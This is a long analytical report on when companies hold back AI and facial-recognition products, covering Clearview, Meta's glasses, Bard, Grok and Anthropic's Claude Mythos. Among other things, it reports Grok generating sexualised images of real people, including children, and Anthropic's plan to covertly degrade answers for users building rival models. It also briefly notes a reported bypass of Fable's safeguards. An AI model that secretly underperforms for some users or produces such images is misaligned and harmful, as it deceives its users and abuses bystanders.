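One argument for refusal is that a company that has tested a model may know its faults better than a general does. Amodei said that current systems were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human. On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine data that anyone may legally buy into a detailed picture of a person's life. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No*, which quotes Amodei on both points, praises Anthropic for insisting on limits but does not consider the company's other military work especially peaceful.

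A rule that permits everything lawful will not close any gap in the law. Legislators could close it, and supporters of the Pentagon would say this is their job, not a company's. But until they do, a company that supplies the capability is helping to create a risk that voters have not had a chance to consider.

The two sides disagree mainly about who should have the final say over how the military uses AI, and less about the uses. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and it had worked under them for two years. The Pentagon might reply that it can't know in advance what a war will require, or how a supplier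 will interpret its own limits during one.

Anthropic accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered several times to help it move to another supplier. This meets much of the objection about democratic control, because a government that can buy elsewhere keeps its freedom to act. But for the same reason, Anthropic's refusal alone could not prevent either use. Other suppliers would also have had to insist on limits at least as strict, and Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic gave them a strong reason not to.

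## Facial recognition: restraint by large companies, then a small entrant

Anthropic lost a lot by refusing the Pentagon, but Google and Facebook lost little by holding back face search for years, because no powerful customer was demanding it. Face search software turns a photo of a face into a list of numbers and looks for the closest matches among faces it has already collected, often from web pages that identify the person. Naming strangers this way became taboo because people can't easily hide their faces in public, and the software works as well for a stalker as for someone who has forgotten a friend's name.

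### What Google and Facebook held back

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, who had recently stepped down as Google's chief executive, said that Google had built a face search tool and decided against releasing it. In *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines*, Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book on the subject, recalled to Allyn that Schmidt said this was the one technology Google had developed and held back, because it was too dangerous in the wrong hands, such as a dictator's. Schmidt also predicted that spring that some other company would release one. Google still didn't release its tool, though it could have justified doing so by arguing that someone else would do it anyway.

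Facebook also built the capability but never offered it to the public. Hill later reported that one of its engineers, Tommer Leyvand, came to a meeting in early 2017 with a smartphone strapped to the brim of his baseball cap. When he looked at a colleague, the phone said the colleague's name.

The norm concerned identifying strangers, and both companies were willing to recognise people the user already knew. Facebook began suggesting the names of friends in uploaded photos in 2010, and Google later let people group their own photos by face.

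Schmidt's concern about dictators sounds like conscience, but Google also had a damaged reputation to protect. In 2010 it had admitted that its Street View cars had collected data from people's home wireless networks. In March 2011 it settled FTC charges that it had misled users about privacy when it launched Buzz, a social network. Another privacy scandal so soon afterwards could have seriously harmed the company.

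### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, the company that released an app for naming strangers in the United States, had almost no reputation to lose. It was started by Hoan Ton-That, an Australian programmer, and Richard Schwartz, a former aide to the New York mayor Rudy Giuliani, and it launched the app in 2017. Its software copied photos from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and many other sites without asking the sites or the people pictured. In Harvard Gazette's *How facial-recognition app poses threat to privacy, civil liberties*, Hill calls what Clearview did "an ethical breakthrough, not a technological one". She said technology companies had all agreed that nobody should build such an app.

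Ton-That and Schwartz first gave the app to possible investors and their friends. One of them, the supermarket owner John Catsimatidis, used it to find out who was having dinner with his daughter. Clearview then offered free trials to police officers, who recommended the app to colleagues. By January 2020 the company had about three billion photos and said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had used its app, though few people outside policing had heard of it.

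Clearview tried to avoid public attention. Its website listed an office address that didn't exist. When Hill asked police officers to search for her face, company representatives phoned the officers to ask whether they were talking to journalists. Her article appeared on January 18, 2020.

Clearview sold its app quietly, which postponed the damage to its reputation from going first. It used the time to win customers who would later defend it because detectives had already solved cases with the app. David Scalzo, one of its investors, told Hill that laws had to determine what was legal but that "you can't ban technology". His argument is close to the excuse that someone else would do it anyway.

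### Earlier releases that drew less attention

The Russian company NTechLab sold face search before Clearview did. In February 2016 it launched FindFace, which matched photos of strangers to profiles on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. The app reportedly gained about half a million users within two months. The photographer Egor Tsvetkov took pictures of metro passengers and used the app to find many of their profiles, to warn about lost privacy. Other users identified women who had appeared in pornography and harassed them. NTechLab closed the public app in 2018 and concentrated on work for governments and businesses, including work on Moscow's network of street cameras.

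PimEyes, which two Polish programmers started in 2017, lets anyone search for a face on the open web. Hill said in 2023 that its database held 2.8 billion faces and a subscription cost about $30 a month, but that it had drawn less attention than Clearview. If the penalty depended only on how much harm a product could do, PimEyes should arguably have faced a larger one than Clearview, because a stalker can subscribe to PimEyes, while Clearview sells mainly to the police.

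This difference arose partly because Clearview was the first face search company that many American journalists and politicians noticed, so it became the example they used. PimEyes was also harder to punish. According to the Harvard Gazette, it was headquartered in the United Arab Emirates and had legal offices in the Caribbean, and the man who ran it lived in the country of Georgia. Publicity still had some effect on PimEyes, which blocked searches for children's faces after Hill wrote about the danger to them.

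### What exposure cost Clearview

Within weeks of Hill's article, Twitter, Google, Facebook and LinkedIn demanded that Clearview stop copying photos from their sites. Clearview refused, claiming a constitutional right to use public information. Then BuzzFeed News obtained a list of organisations that had tried the app, including large retailers. By then Clearview was facing lawsuits in Illinois, and in May 2020 it promised to drop its private customers. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union made most of that promise permanent across the United States. Clearview's private market closed mainly because of lawsuits, and there is little sign that customers left in disgust.

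Regulators in Italy, Greece, France, the Netherlands and Britain have fined Clearview a total of roughly €100 million. The company has resisted paying and says European privacy law doesn't apply to it because it has no offices or customers in Europe. In the 2026 Czech article *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová describes the case as a test of Europe's ability to enforce its privacy law, and says the test is not going well so far.

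Orders to delete data may matter more to Clearview than fines. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that the company was still fighting its British fine in October 2026 and argued that an order to delete data could end its business. Even if Clearview can ignore a fine from abroad, it may still fear losing the photos its product depends on.

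Clearview has kept growing despite all this. Its collection went from three billion photos in early 2020 to 30 billion in 2023, and Vlačihová's headline figure is 60 billion faces. Investors valued the company at about $130 million in 2021 and $225 million in early 2024. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement signed a $3.75 million contract with Clearview in September 2025. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that another federal agency, the Bureau of Indian Affairs, was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking only six accounts for missing-person investigations.

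Clearview AI is also extending what it sells. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could match a face and then automatically research the person's background and associates.

As in the pollution cases, the people harmed are bystanders, and Clearview's customers get the service they pay for. Some uses have made the company popular. Police used Clearview to identify people who attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and Ukraine used it to identify dead Russian soldiers. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who had criticised the company, conceded to an audience that these examples "complicate the story".

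Clearview lost some police customers because of its bad reputation. Within a week of Hill's article, New Jersey's attorney general told the state's police to stop using the app, and the company left Canada in July 2020 while privacy regulators there were investigating it. Clearview might have grown faster without the scandal, but the damage to its reputation was not enough to stop it.

### Why the large companies did not follow

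By 2023, according to Hill, several smaller companies were copying Clearview with their own face search apps. Allyn reported that year that most Silicon Valley watchers expected the large companies to release face search eventually, as they had released chatbots after OpenAI did. More than three years later, neither Google nor Meta, Facebook's parent company, appears to have released a tool that can identify any stranger from a photo.

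Unlike OpenAI, Clearview took no business from large companies such as Google. Google didn't lose users when the police got a better way to search for faces, so it lost almost nothing by waiting. ChatGPT, however, threatened Google's main source of income. A rival's release may reduce the reputational penalty for releasing a similar product, but a company also needs a reason to release one.

It isn't clear that Clearview's release lowered the reputational penalty. The company remained a scandal for years, and a large company that copied it would have been compared to it. The legal penalties for a breach had not fallen either.

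### Three companies withdraw in one week

Concern for reputation can also spread restraint from one company to others. On June 8, 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer sold general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software two days later, and Microsoft made a similar promise the day after that.

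| Company | Promise in June 2020 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | No more general-purpose facial recognition | Won a £54.7 million British government contract in 2023 for a biometrics system that can match faces |
| Amazon | No police use of Rekognition for one year | Extended the pause indefinitely in 2021. A government list published in 2024 included an FBI project using Rekognition, which Amazon said did not break the pause |
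| Microsoft | No sales to American police until a national law regulates them | Congress has passed no such law. In 2024 Microsoft also banned American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition |

Public attention to the police changed that week, while the technology and the law stayed the same. Each withdrawal also made it more awkward for the remaining companies to keep selling, because journalists could now ask why they had not stopped too. This is the reverse of the first-release penalty, because a company that might have gone unnoticed among several sellers risked becoming the last well-known one.

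The companies may also have held back partly because they expected new laws. Krishna's letter went to the sponsors of a police reform bill that would have restricted facial recognition, and all three companies asked Congress for national rules. They also had practical reasons to be careful, since researchers had shown that the software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

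The large companies gave up little revenue. Amazon's best-known police customer for facial recognition, a sheriff's office in Oregon, had reportedly been paying only a few dollars a month. Specialists such as NEC and Idemia, which depend on government customers, kept selling facial recognition, so the police didn't lose access to it, just as the Pentagon didn't lose Project Maven when Google left.

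### Face tagging and body cameras

In November 2021 Meta announced that Facebook would stop recognising faces in photos and delete more than a billion faceprints, the lists of numbers that represent faces. It dropped the feature even though more than a third of Facebook's daily users had switched it on, citing growing public concern and the lack of clear rules. Meta had a reason to look more careful, because weeks earlier the former employee Frances Haugen had accused Facebook of putting profit before safety. But reputation may not have been the only motive, since a judge had approved a $650 million settlement over the same feature that February.

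Facebook gave up the product but kept the underlying software, so it could still rebuild the product. In October 2024 Meta began testing facial recognition again, to detect fraudulent advertisements that used celebrities' faces and to help people recover their accounts. Both uses protect Meta's own customers, which makes them easier to defend than identifying strangers.

Axon had kept facial recognition out of its body cameras since 2019, when its ethics board advised that the technology was not yet reliable enough. In December 2025 the police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the test was early field research, not a product launch. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, criticised the company for going ahead without enough public debate.

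Axon does not seem to have been following a rival. Motorola Solutions, its main competitor in body cameras, said it could add the same feature but had chosen not to use it to pick people out of a crowd. Axon's decision fits the explanation that it was waiting for better technology. The decision also came after Axon had lost the advisers whose resignation could embarrass it.

### Meta plans to name people through its glasses

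Meta's plan for its smart glasses came closer to breaking the taboo than any of these. The company had considered facial recognition for its first Ray-Ban glasses in 2021 but dropped it because of technical problems and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair of Meta's glasses to face search engines, including PimEyes, so that the wearer could look up people in the street.

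In May 2025 Meta's hardware division, Reality Labs, wrote in a memo that Meta would launch a feature called Name Tag "during a dynamic political environment", when many of the groups likely to attack the company would be busy with other concerns. The New York Times revealed the memo in February 2026. Meta planned to offer the feature first to people attending a conference for the blind and then to everyone, but did not do so in 2025.

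The memo implies that the amount of criticism Meta would face depends on timing. Meta hoped to benefit from campaigners being distracted, much as carmakers benefit from a distracted press when their recalls follow a competitor's, but it did not plan to wait for a competitor. The memo also acknowledged "safety and privacy risks", according to The Independent's *Meta plans to add facial recognition software to its glasses*. Meta responded to the report that it was still "thinking through the options".

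The harm would depend heavily on whom the glasses could identify. According to the Times, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses*, they might identify only people connected to the wearer on a Meta service, or also strangers with a public account on a service such as Instagram. People familiar with the plans said the feature would not let a wearer look up just anyone. But Instagram has more than three billion monthly users, so even a tool limited to its public accounts could identify many of the strangers a wearer meets.

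More than 70 organisations protested against the plan. Meta maintained that it had made no final decision, but by then it had built much of the system. On June 4, 2026, WIRED reported that Meta had been putting parts of it into the app for its glasses since January. People had installed the app on more than 50 million phones.

The system could turn faces from the glasses into faceprints and compare them with a database on the user's phone. It also cropped and stored faces it could not identify, for later processing. Meta had not activated any of this for users. Buchodi (2026), in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, triggered the software directly with a test photo. The software found a face, turned it into 2,048 numbers, searched an index on the phone and displayed "Person Recognized". But Buchodi could not show that it worked for ordinary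 users, and did not see Meta sending names or faces to the phone for matching.

Meta removed nearly all the code on June 5, one day after WIRED's report. Its head of communications, Andy Stone, had said the company could not answer questions about the system because "the feature does not exist". He later called the feature purely exploratory, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

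In *VICTORY*, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation credited the public outcry for the removal. Meta denied that the timing had anything to do with WIRED's report, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). Meta removed the code one day after the report, so coincidence is hard to believe. But the removal is weak evidence of lasting restraint, because deleting an inactive feature loses Meta no sales and it can put the code back.

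The company did not stop working on the idea. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* revealed that Meta also had a licence for software from Rank One Computing, which earns about 80% of its revenue from governments. The licence covered up to 10 million faces and was still active after the removal. In August the patent office published a Meta patent on using facial recognition to make video highlights of an evening with friends (Cox, 2026, *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People*). Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is weaker evidence of Meta's plans than the licence.

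Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, defended the idea in July. In Hutchinson (2026), *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, he says that blind people ask for help knowing who is in the room more than for anything else, and that veterans with brain injuries have asked for reminders of whom they are talking to. He stressed that they wanted to recognise people they knew and were not asking for a central database of faces. Holding the feature back therefore harms some people. A version that recognised only people who had agreed to it would meet much of this need without naming strangers, but it would not identify friends who had never signed up.

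Bystanders can put more pressure on Meta than on Clearview because they can see who is wearing Meta's glasses. They can ask a wearer in a café to take the glasses off, but they cannot tell which detective is running a Clearview search. Bell (2026) reported in *The Meta Glasses backlash is changing how (or if) people use them* that by July, online criticism was affecting how people wore the glasses and whether they wore them at all. If owners stop wearing them, bystanders' anger has reached Meta's customers and begun to threaten its sales.

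In September Meta announced glasses without a camera, starting at $349. It also announced dozens of models with cameras, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Meta launches camera-free AI glasses amid privacy pushback*. The company was adding an option for customers worried about privacy, and it evidently still expected to sell many glasses with cameras.

Governments had also begun to act. *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* (Constantin, 2026) reported that New York had banned smart glasses from all 1,240 of its courts, while Meta was testing glasses whose sensors stay on. By early December, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain were asking for a common European position on smart glasses, with facial recognition among their concerns. The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen agreed that safeguards were necessary but was confident in the existing rules, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul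 Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). Meta appears not to have released Name Tag by then, though it had not ruled out doing so.

### Separating reputation from law

American companies have paid more to settle lawsuits over facial recognition than Clearview is worth. An Illinois law of 2008 lets people sue a company that collects their faceprints without written consent, for $1,000 each if the company was careless and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. Facebook's $650 million settlement resolved a lawsuit under this law, and in 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar claims. Both cases concerned a feature that suggested names for people in users' photos, which is much milder than naming strangers. A face search tool that covered ten million people in Illinois could in theory cost its maker $10 billion, at $1,000 each.

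Investors valued Clearview at $225 million, which gives a rough idea of what a company could gain from face search. That is less than a sixth of what Meta paid Texas alone. A large company might earn more than Clearview does, especially if it sold face search to the public. But in the police market, the legal risk would have been enough to keep Google and Meta out, even without any harm to their reputations.

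Household cameras show the effect of law more directly. In December 2025 Amazon began offering a feature for its Ring doorbells that recognises familiar visitors, but not in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which all restrict the collection of faceprints. Google had already withheld a similar feature for its Nest cameras in Illinois. People in Illinois presumably don't think much worse of Amazon and Google than people in neighbouring Indiana do, so reputation can't explain why the companies offer these features in Indiana but not in Illinois.

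Strict laws in two states can discourage a release across the whole country, so the absence of face search in Indiana does not show that reputation or conscience keeps it off the market. Face search is harder to confine to one state than a doorbell feature, which a company can switch off by address. A collection of photos from the internet includes people from Illinois wherever the customer lives, and the company would have to identify them before it could leave them out.

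Legal risk explains Google's original decision less well. Schmidt spoke in 2011, when few people had heard of the Illinois law and four years before users sued Facebook under it. Google was already worried about regulators, but it had no billion-dollar settlements to consider. Reputation and conscience probably mattered more then, and the law later gave companies a separate reason to hold back.

Meta's memo is the best internal document in these cases, because Reality Labs wrote it before the decision and didn't expect the public to read it. It shows that fear of criticism influenced when Meta planned to release the feature and to whom, but not that this fear would have stopped the release, since the memo is a plan to go ahead. It is also unknown why Meta missed the conference in 2025.

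Rivals' releases had little visible effect on the large companies. Google and Facebook did not release similar products after FindFace, PimEyes and Clearview did, and Meta returned to the idea of facial recognition for its glasses before any large competitor had released it. By then the technology had improved and the political climate had changed. If Meta expected less damage to its reputation, that was because it thought critics would be distracted.

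The clearest support for reputation as a restraint is that famous companies held back facial recognition while Clearview, which was unknown, released it. But legal liability could also explain the difference. Facebook had billions of dollars for plaintiffs to claim, while Clearview had too little to settle a national class action in cash. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that instead gave the people in Clearview's photos a 23% stake in the company, so they will receive more if it does well.

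## Chatbots and frontier models: held back, then released

No large company appears to have followed Clearview AI into face search. Developers of language models have held back products too, but they have usually released them, or something similar, within months or a few years. An early case was GPT-2, an OpenAI model that could write plausible paragraphs.

### GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only its smallest version, with 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It withheld the full version, which had 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that other researchers could build a copy, and hoped to gain some time to discuss what laboratories should publish.

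Many people accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, recalls that the gesture "felt like theater" because OpenAI had nothing at stake. It had no product to sell at the time, so it lost no revenue by waiting. The decision also got far more press coverage than an ordinary research paper would have.

That June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, announced that he had copied the full GPT-2 model and would publish it on July 1. He had spent about 200 hours and less than 1,000 euros on it, using free computing from Google. He wrote a long essay defending his plan and asked readers to change his mind. He did not change it after an hour's conversation with OpenAI's staff, but he did after talking with Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher. Leahy came to think that GPT-2 mattered less than the habit of respecting other people's safety concerns, which researchers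 would need once someone built something truly dangerous.

Leahy gave up little by withholding his copy, which turned out to be weaker than even the small model OpenAI had already published. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own full-size copy, so OpenAI's restraint had kept a model of that size from the public for about six months. OpenAI, which had been publishing larger versions in stages, released the full model on November 5 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

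OpenAI never published the parameters of its next model, GPT-3. Instead, from 2020 it sold access over the internet, which let it cut off people who misused the model and charge for every use. From then on, it had both a safety reason and a commercial reason to keep the parameters of its best models private.

### Google's chatbot by date

Google was developing its own chatbot in these years, first called Meena and then LaMDA. Much of the following comes from Fox Business.

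| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | Microsoft withdraws its chatbot Tay within a day of release. The episode later worries some of Google's staff |
| 2020 | Google describes Meena in a research paper. Managers refuse to release it even in a limited form |
| May 2021 | Sundar Pichai presents two recorded conversations with LaMDA, which plays the planet Pluto and a paper aeroplane |
| May 2022 | Google considers releasing a version of LaMDA at its annual conference, then decides against it |
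| August 2022 | Google lets the public try LaMDA in a few structured scenarios |
| November 30, 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Pichai and Jeff Dean tell staff that mistakes could damage trust in Google |
| February 6, 2023 | Google announces Bard, a day before Microsoft presents its new Bing |
| February 8, 2023 | Alphabet's shares fall after the press reports an error in Bard's demonstration |
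| March 21, 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public in the United States and Britain |

To test whether reputation is holding a company back, one can check whether internal documents mention it, whether restraint ends when a rival moves, and whether companies with less to lose hold back less. The earliest evidence for the first test comes from 2020. Gaurav Nemade, a former Google product manager, recalled that the company's leaders rejected even a limited release of its chatbot because it did not meet Google's principles on safety and fairness. Google had published those principles two years earlier, partly to repair its reputation after the protests over Project Maven.

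Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had claimed that LaMDA was sentient, gave a more revealing but less reliable account of the 2022 decision. He said Google dropped the release after his claim began to cause controversy inside the company. If he was right, Google changed its plans because it feared embarrassment, not because the software had become worse. But Google had dismissed Lemoine by the time he gave this account, and it made him central to the decision.

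Google said that a research prototype is far from a product people can safely use every day. It had good grounds for this, since models related to LaMDA sometimes invented restaurants, and Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years. The prototype's immaturity explains quite well why Google refused to launch a public product in 2020, but it explains less well why Google also refused the developers' request to give outside researchers access, because researchers expect a prototype to have faults and can help find them.

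Jen Gennai's proposal to accept lower fairness scores suggests that the technology's immaturity also doesn't explain what changed between December 2022 and February 2023. Google said that it often reassesses the conditions for a release, and that because of the excitement it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. Axios mentions reports that the company had declared a "code red" to ship AI projects faster. Google also announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event, when it could be almost certain that a rival was about to put a chatbot into search. In the earlier example, a one-in-three chance of losing the race was enough to prompt pre-emption.

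The other rival explanation is that Google was protecting its search business, whose advertising brought in most of Alphabet's $283 billion revenue in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question directly leaves fewer links for advertisers to pay for. This explanation passes the second and third tests just as well as the reputation explanation. Waiting no longer protected search once ChatGPT had appeared, and OpenAI had no search business to lose.

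Google's caution clearly extended beyond products that threatened its search advertising. In January 2023 it published a paper and samples from MusicLM, which turns written descriptions into music, but did not release the tool. It had treated its image generator, Imagen, the same way in 2022. Neither would have drawn many searches away from Google, though copyright may also have worried it in the case of music. Concern for its reputation was probably a major reason for this caution until ChatGPT appeared, and the threat to search then outweighed that concern.

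### What Bard's error cost

In the demonstration, Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet's shares fell almost 8% on February 8, a loss of about $100 billion, while the American market fell about 1%. Measured as an abnormal return, this is one of the largest losses any AI mistake has caused, although the error hurt nobody and left nothing to repair.

Most of that loss probably reflected doubts about Google's ability to compete rather than a reputational penalty in the strict sense. Microsoft had just shown investors a rival to Google's search engine, and Bard's mistake suggested that Google was not ready to compete with it. Microsoft's demonstration that week also contained errors, but Microsoft had less to lose because its share of the search market was small, and its stock did not fall comparably. Alphabet's stock had recovered the loss by the spring.

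At a staff meeting in March, one employee called the demonstration "demoralizing" and another said the launch looked like a knee-jerk reaction (Mollman, 2023, *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*). Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that Bard had not launched and that Google was still testing it. Investors had reacted badly despite that distinction. Staff who had worried in December about falling behind were now complaining about haste, so Google's managers could expect internal criticism whether they moved quickly or waited.

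### Meta after Galactica

Meta's failure with Galactica, which it withdrew after three days in November 2022, made the company more careful only briefly. In February 2023 it gave a new language model, LLaMA, to researchers who applied for access. Someone leaked the parameters online about a week later. That July Meta released its successor, Llama 2, which anyone could download and most companies could use commercially. By then ChatGPT had made it normal to release a chatbot that made mistakes, and developers admired Meta for giving away the kind of model that OpenAI and Google kept closed.

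Meta didn't choose the leak, so it is an imperfect test of the company's restraint. But Meta learned from it that people could download a capable model without immediate disaster, which lowered the penalty it could expect for releasing the next one openly.

### Grok and the undressed photographs

Google and Meta had reputations that a bad chatbot could damage. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had advertised its chatbot Grok as having fewer limits than rival chatbots. xAI also owned the social network X, where Grok answers users in public. In August 2025, xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for sexual content.

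In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit photos that other people had posted. Users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly. Some of the people in the photos were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's posts that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk at first responded to some of the edited pictures with jokes.

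Governments acted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in the second week of January. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12, California's attorney general opened one on January 14, and the European Commission opened one on January 26.

Those with commercial power over xAI did much less in public. Three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, but both companies kept the apps available. Apple, Disney and IBM had stopped advertising on X in November 2023 over antisemitic posts, but no group of large advertisers appears to have left over the images. Many of the advertisers who cared most had already gone. Apptopia, which tracks app use, estimated that Grok had a larger share of the American chatbot market in January than in December.

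On January 6, with the scandal already in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Investors had presumably agreed to most of this before the images spread, so the sum doesn't show that they weighed and dismissed the scandal. The Pentagon's decision is clearer evidence, because Pete Hegseth announced on January 12 that Grok would join the military's AI systems, the same week other governments were blocking it.

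On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok in public replies. Critics said this turned the abuse into a paid service. About five days later, X said Grok on X would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. It also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal. Reporters found that Grok's separate app still made such images for a time. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access to Grok within weeks, after X promised safeguards.

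The order of events suggests that legal pressure changed the product more than lost business did. The second restriction came after two countries had blocked Grok and investigations had begun, and part of it applied only where the images were illegal. As in the pollution cases, the victims were mostly bystanders who had no business to withdraw. Some were X users who could leave, but leaving would not have stopped others from editing their photos. Grok's customers had chosen a chatbot that promised fewer limits. A company known for that loses less business by breaking a norm, because few of its customers expected it to follow the norm.

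Publicity still mattered, because governments would probably have moved more slowly without it. The experience also gave rivals little reason to follow Grok. The large competitors kept their rules against sexualised images of real people and lost no important business to Grok as a result, although some users found ways around the rules.

### Claude Mythos and the chosen few

Anthropic took the opposite approach in April 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and write working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in), and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a flaw in the video software FFmpeg on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was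 not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Access went to organisations whose software many others depend on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others received the model to check their own code and open-source code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries joined later. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

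Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its best model, Mythos Preview, while competing closely with OpenAI for programmers. It also promised up to $100 million in free use, which cost it less than that to provide, and gave $4 million to open-source organisations. But ordinary customers might not have bought much at Mythos Preview's price. After the free period, partners paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic sold to everyone later that spring. A model that expensive may also have been hard to serve to millions of people, so Anthropic might not have been able to make some of those sales.

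Anthropic gained a great deal of goodwill in return. In *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (2026), Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, credited the company with "extraordinarily responsible and ethical standards". She also described an emergency meeting that the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve held with large banks because of the model. Bau, who had dismissed the caution over GPT-2, praised Anthropic because this time the danger had appeared in the laboratory and the company could have made real money by ignoring it.

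Bau's distinction explains when withholding a model can build a reputation. If a company gives up nothing by withholding it, a careless company could easily do the same, so outsiders learn little. The more the company gives up, the fewer careless companies would be willing to imitate it. Klein and Leffler's honest seller makes a similar sacrifice.

### Was it marketing?

Sam Altman's complaint about "fear-based marketing" had some support outside OpenAI. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the analyst Ben Thompson sympathises with those who make this charge, since Anthropic released a version of the model only two months after calling it too dangerous to release. But he accepts that the cautious release may have been justified. He thinks Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, and that their belief attracts researchers, including many who left OpenAI. He notes that the policies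 this belief leads to also happen to be good for business.

There is good evidence that the danger was real. The developers of OpenBSD and FFmpeg patched the flaws that Mythos found. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the British government's AI Security Institute, counts the April advances of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest it has seen in this field. This supports Anthropic's warning but weakens its claim to be exceptional, because a competitor made a similar advance in the same month. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models.

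Anthropic could have been both sincere and self-interested. Eight months later, it still restricted access to the version without the usual safeguards. If it had wanted only attention, it could have dropped the limits once it got that attention. The company also said that its scaling policy had not required it to withhold Mythos Preview, so it was not merely following a written rule.

### What became available, and on what terms

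On June 9, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable belongs to the same class of model as Mythos but has safeguards that detect risky requests about cybersecurity or biology and usually pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, as saying that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in these safeguards. Anthropic also had a financial reason to have its best model on the market, because it had filed confidentially to sell shares just over a week earlier.

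| Model | When, in 2026 | Who could use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Selected organisations, eventually about 200 | Fewer limits on security work |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Anyone, until the US government intervened | A weaker model answers most risky requests |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | By June | Organisations that register with OpenAI | More permissive for security work |
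| GLM-5.3 | About the end of August | Anyone who downloads it | Free licence, with safeguards that are easy to bypass |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Vetted security teams and life scientists | The same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with fewer limits |

Anthropic had also planned to secretly make Fable less useful to people building competing AI models, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of use. After customers and developers objected, it agreed to pass these requests openly to Opus 4.8. This quick reversal fits the research on who can punish a company, because secretly worse answers would have hurt customers directly.

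Shortly after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had revealed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find too. The government later lifted the controls.

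Thompson asks why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous, and why it then fought a government that took the danger seriously. Anthropic answers that the safeguards made the difference. But a company that builds its reputation on a warning encourages others to judge it by that warning, so a developer might have faced fewer questions in June if it had said less in April.

Zhipu AI, a Chinese company known abroad as Z.ai, then built a reputation by releasing GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented it as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers also needed the best tools. To them, Anthropic's restraint looked like favouritism towards large companies.

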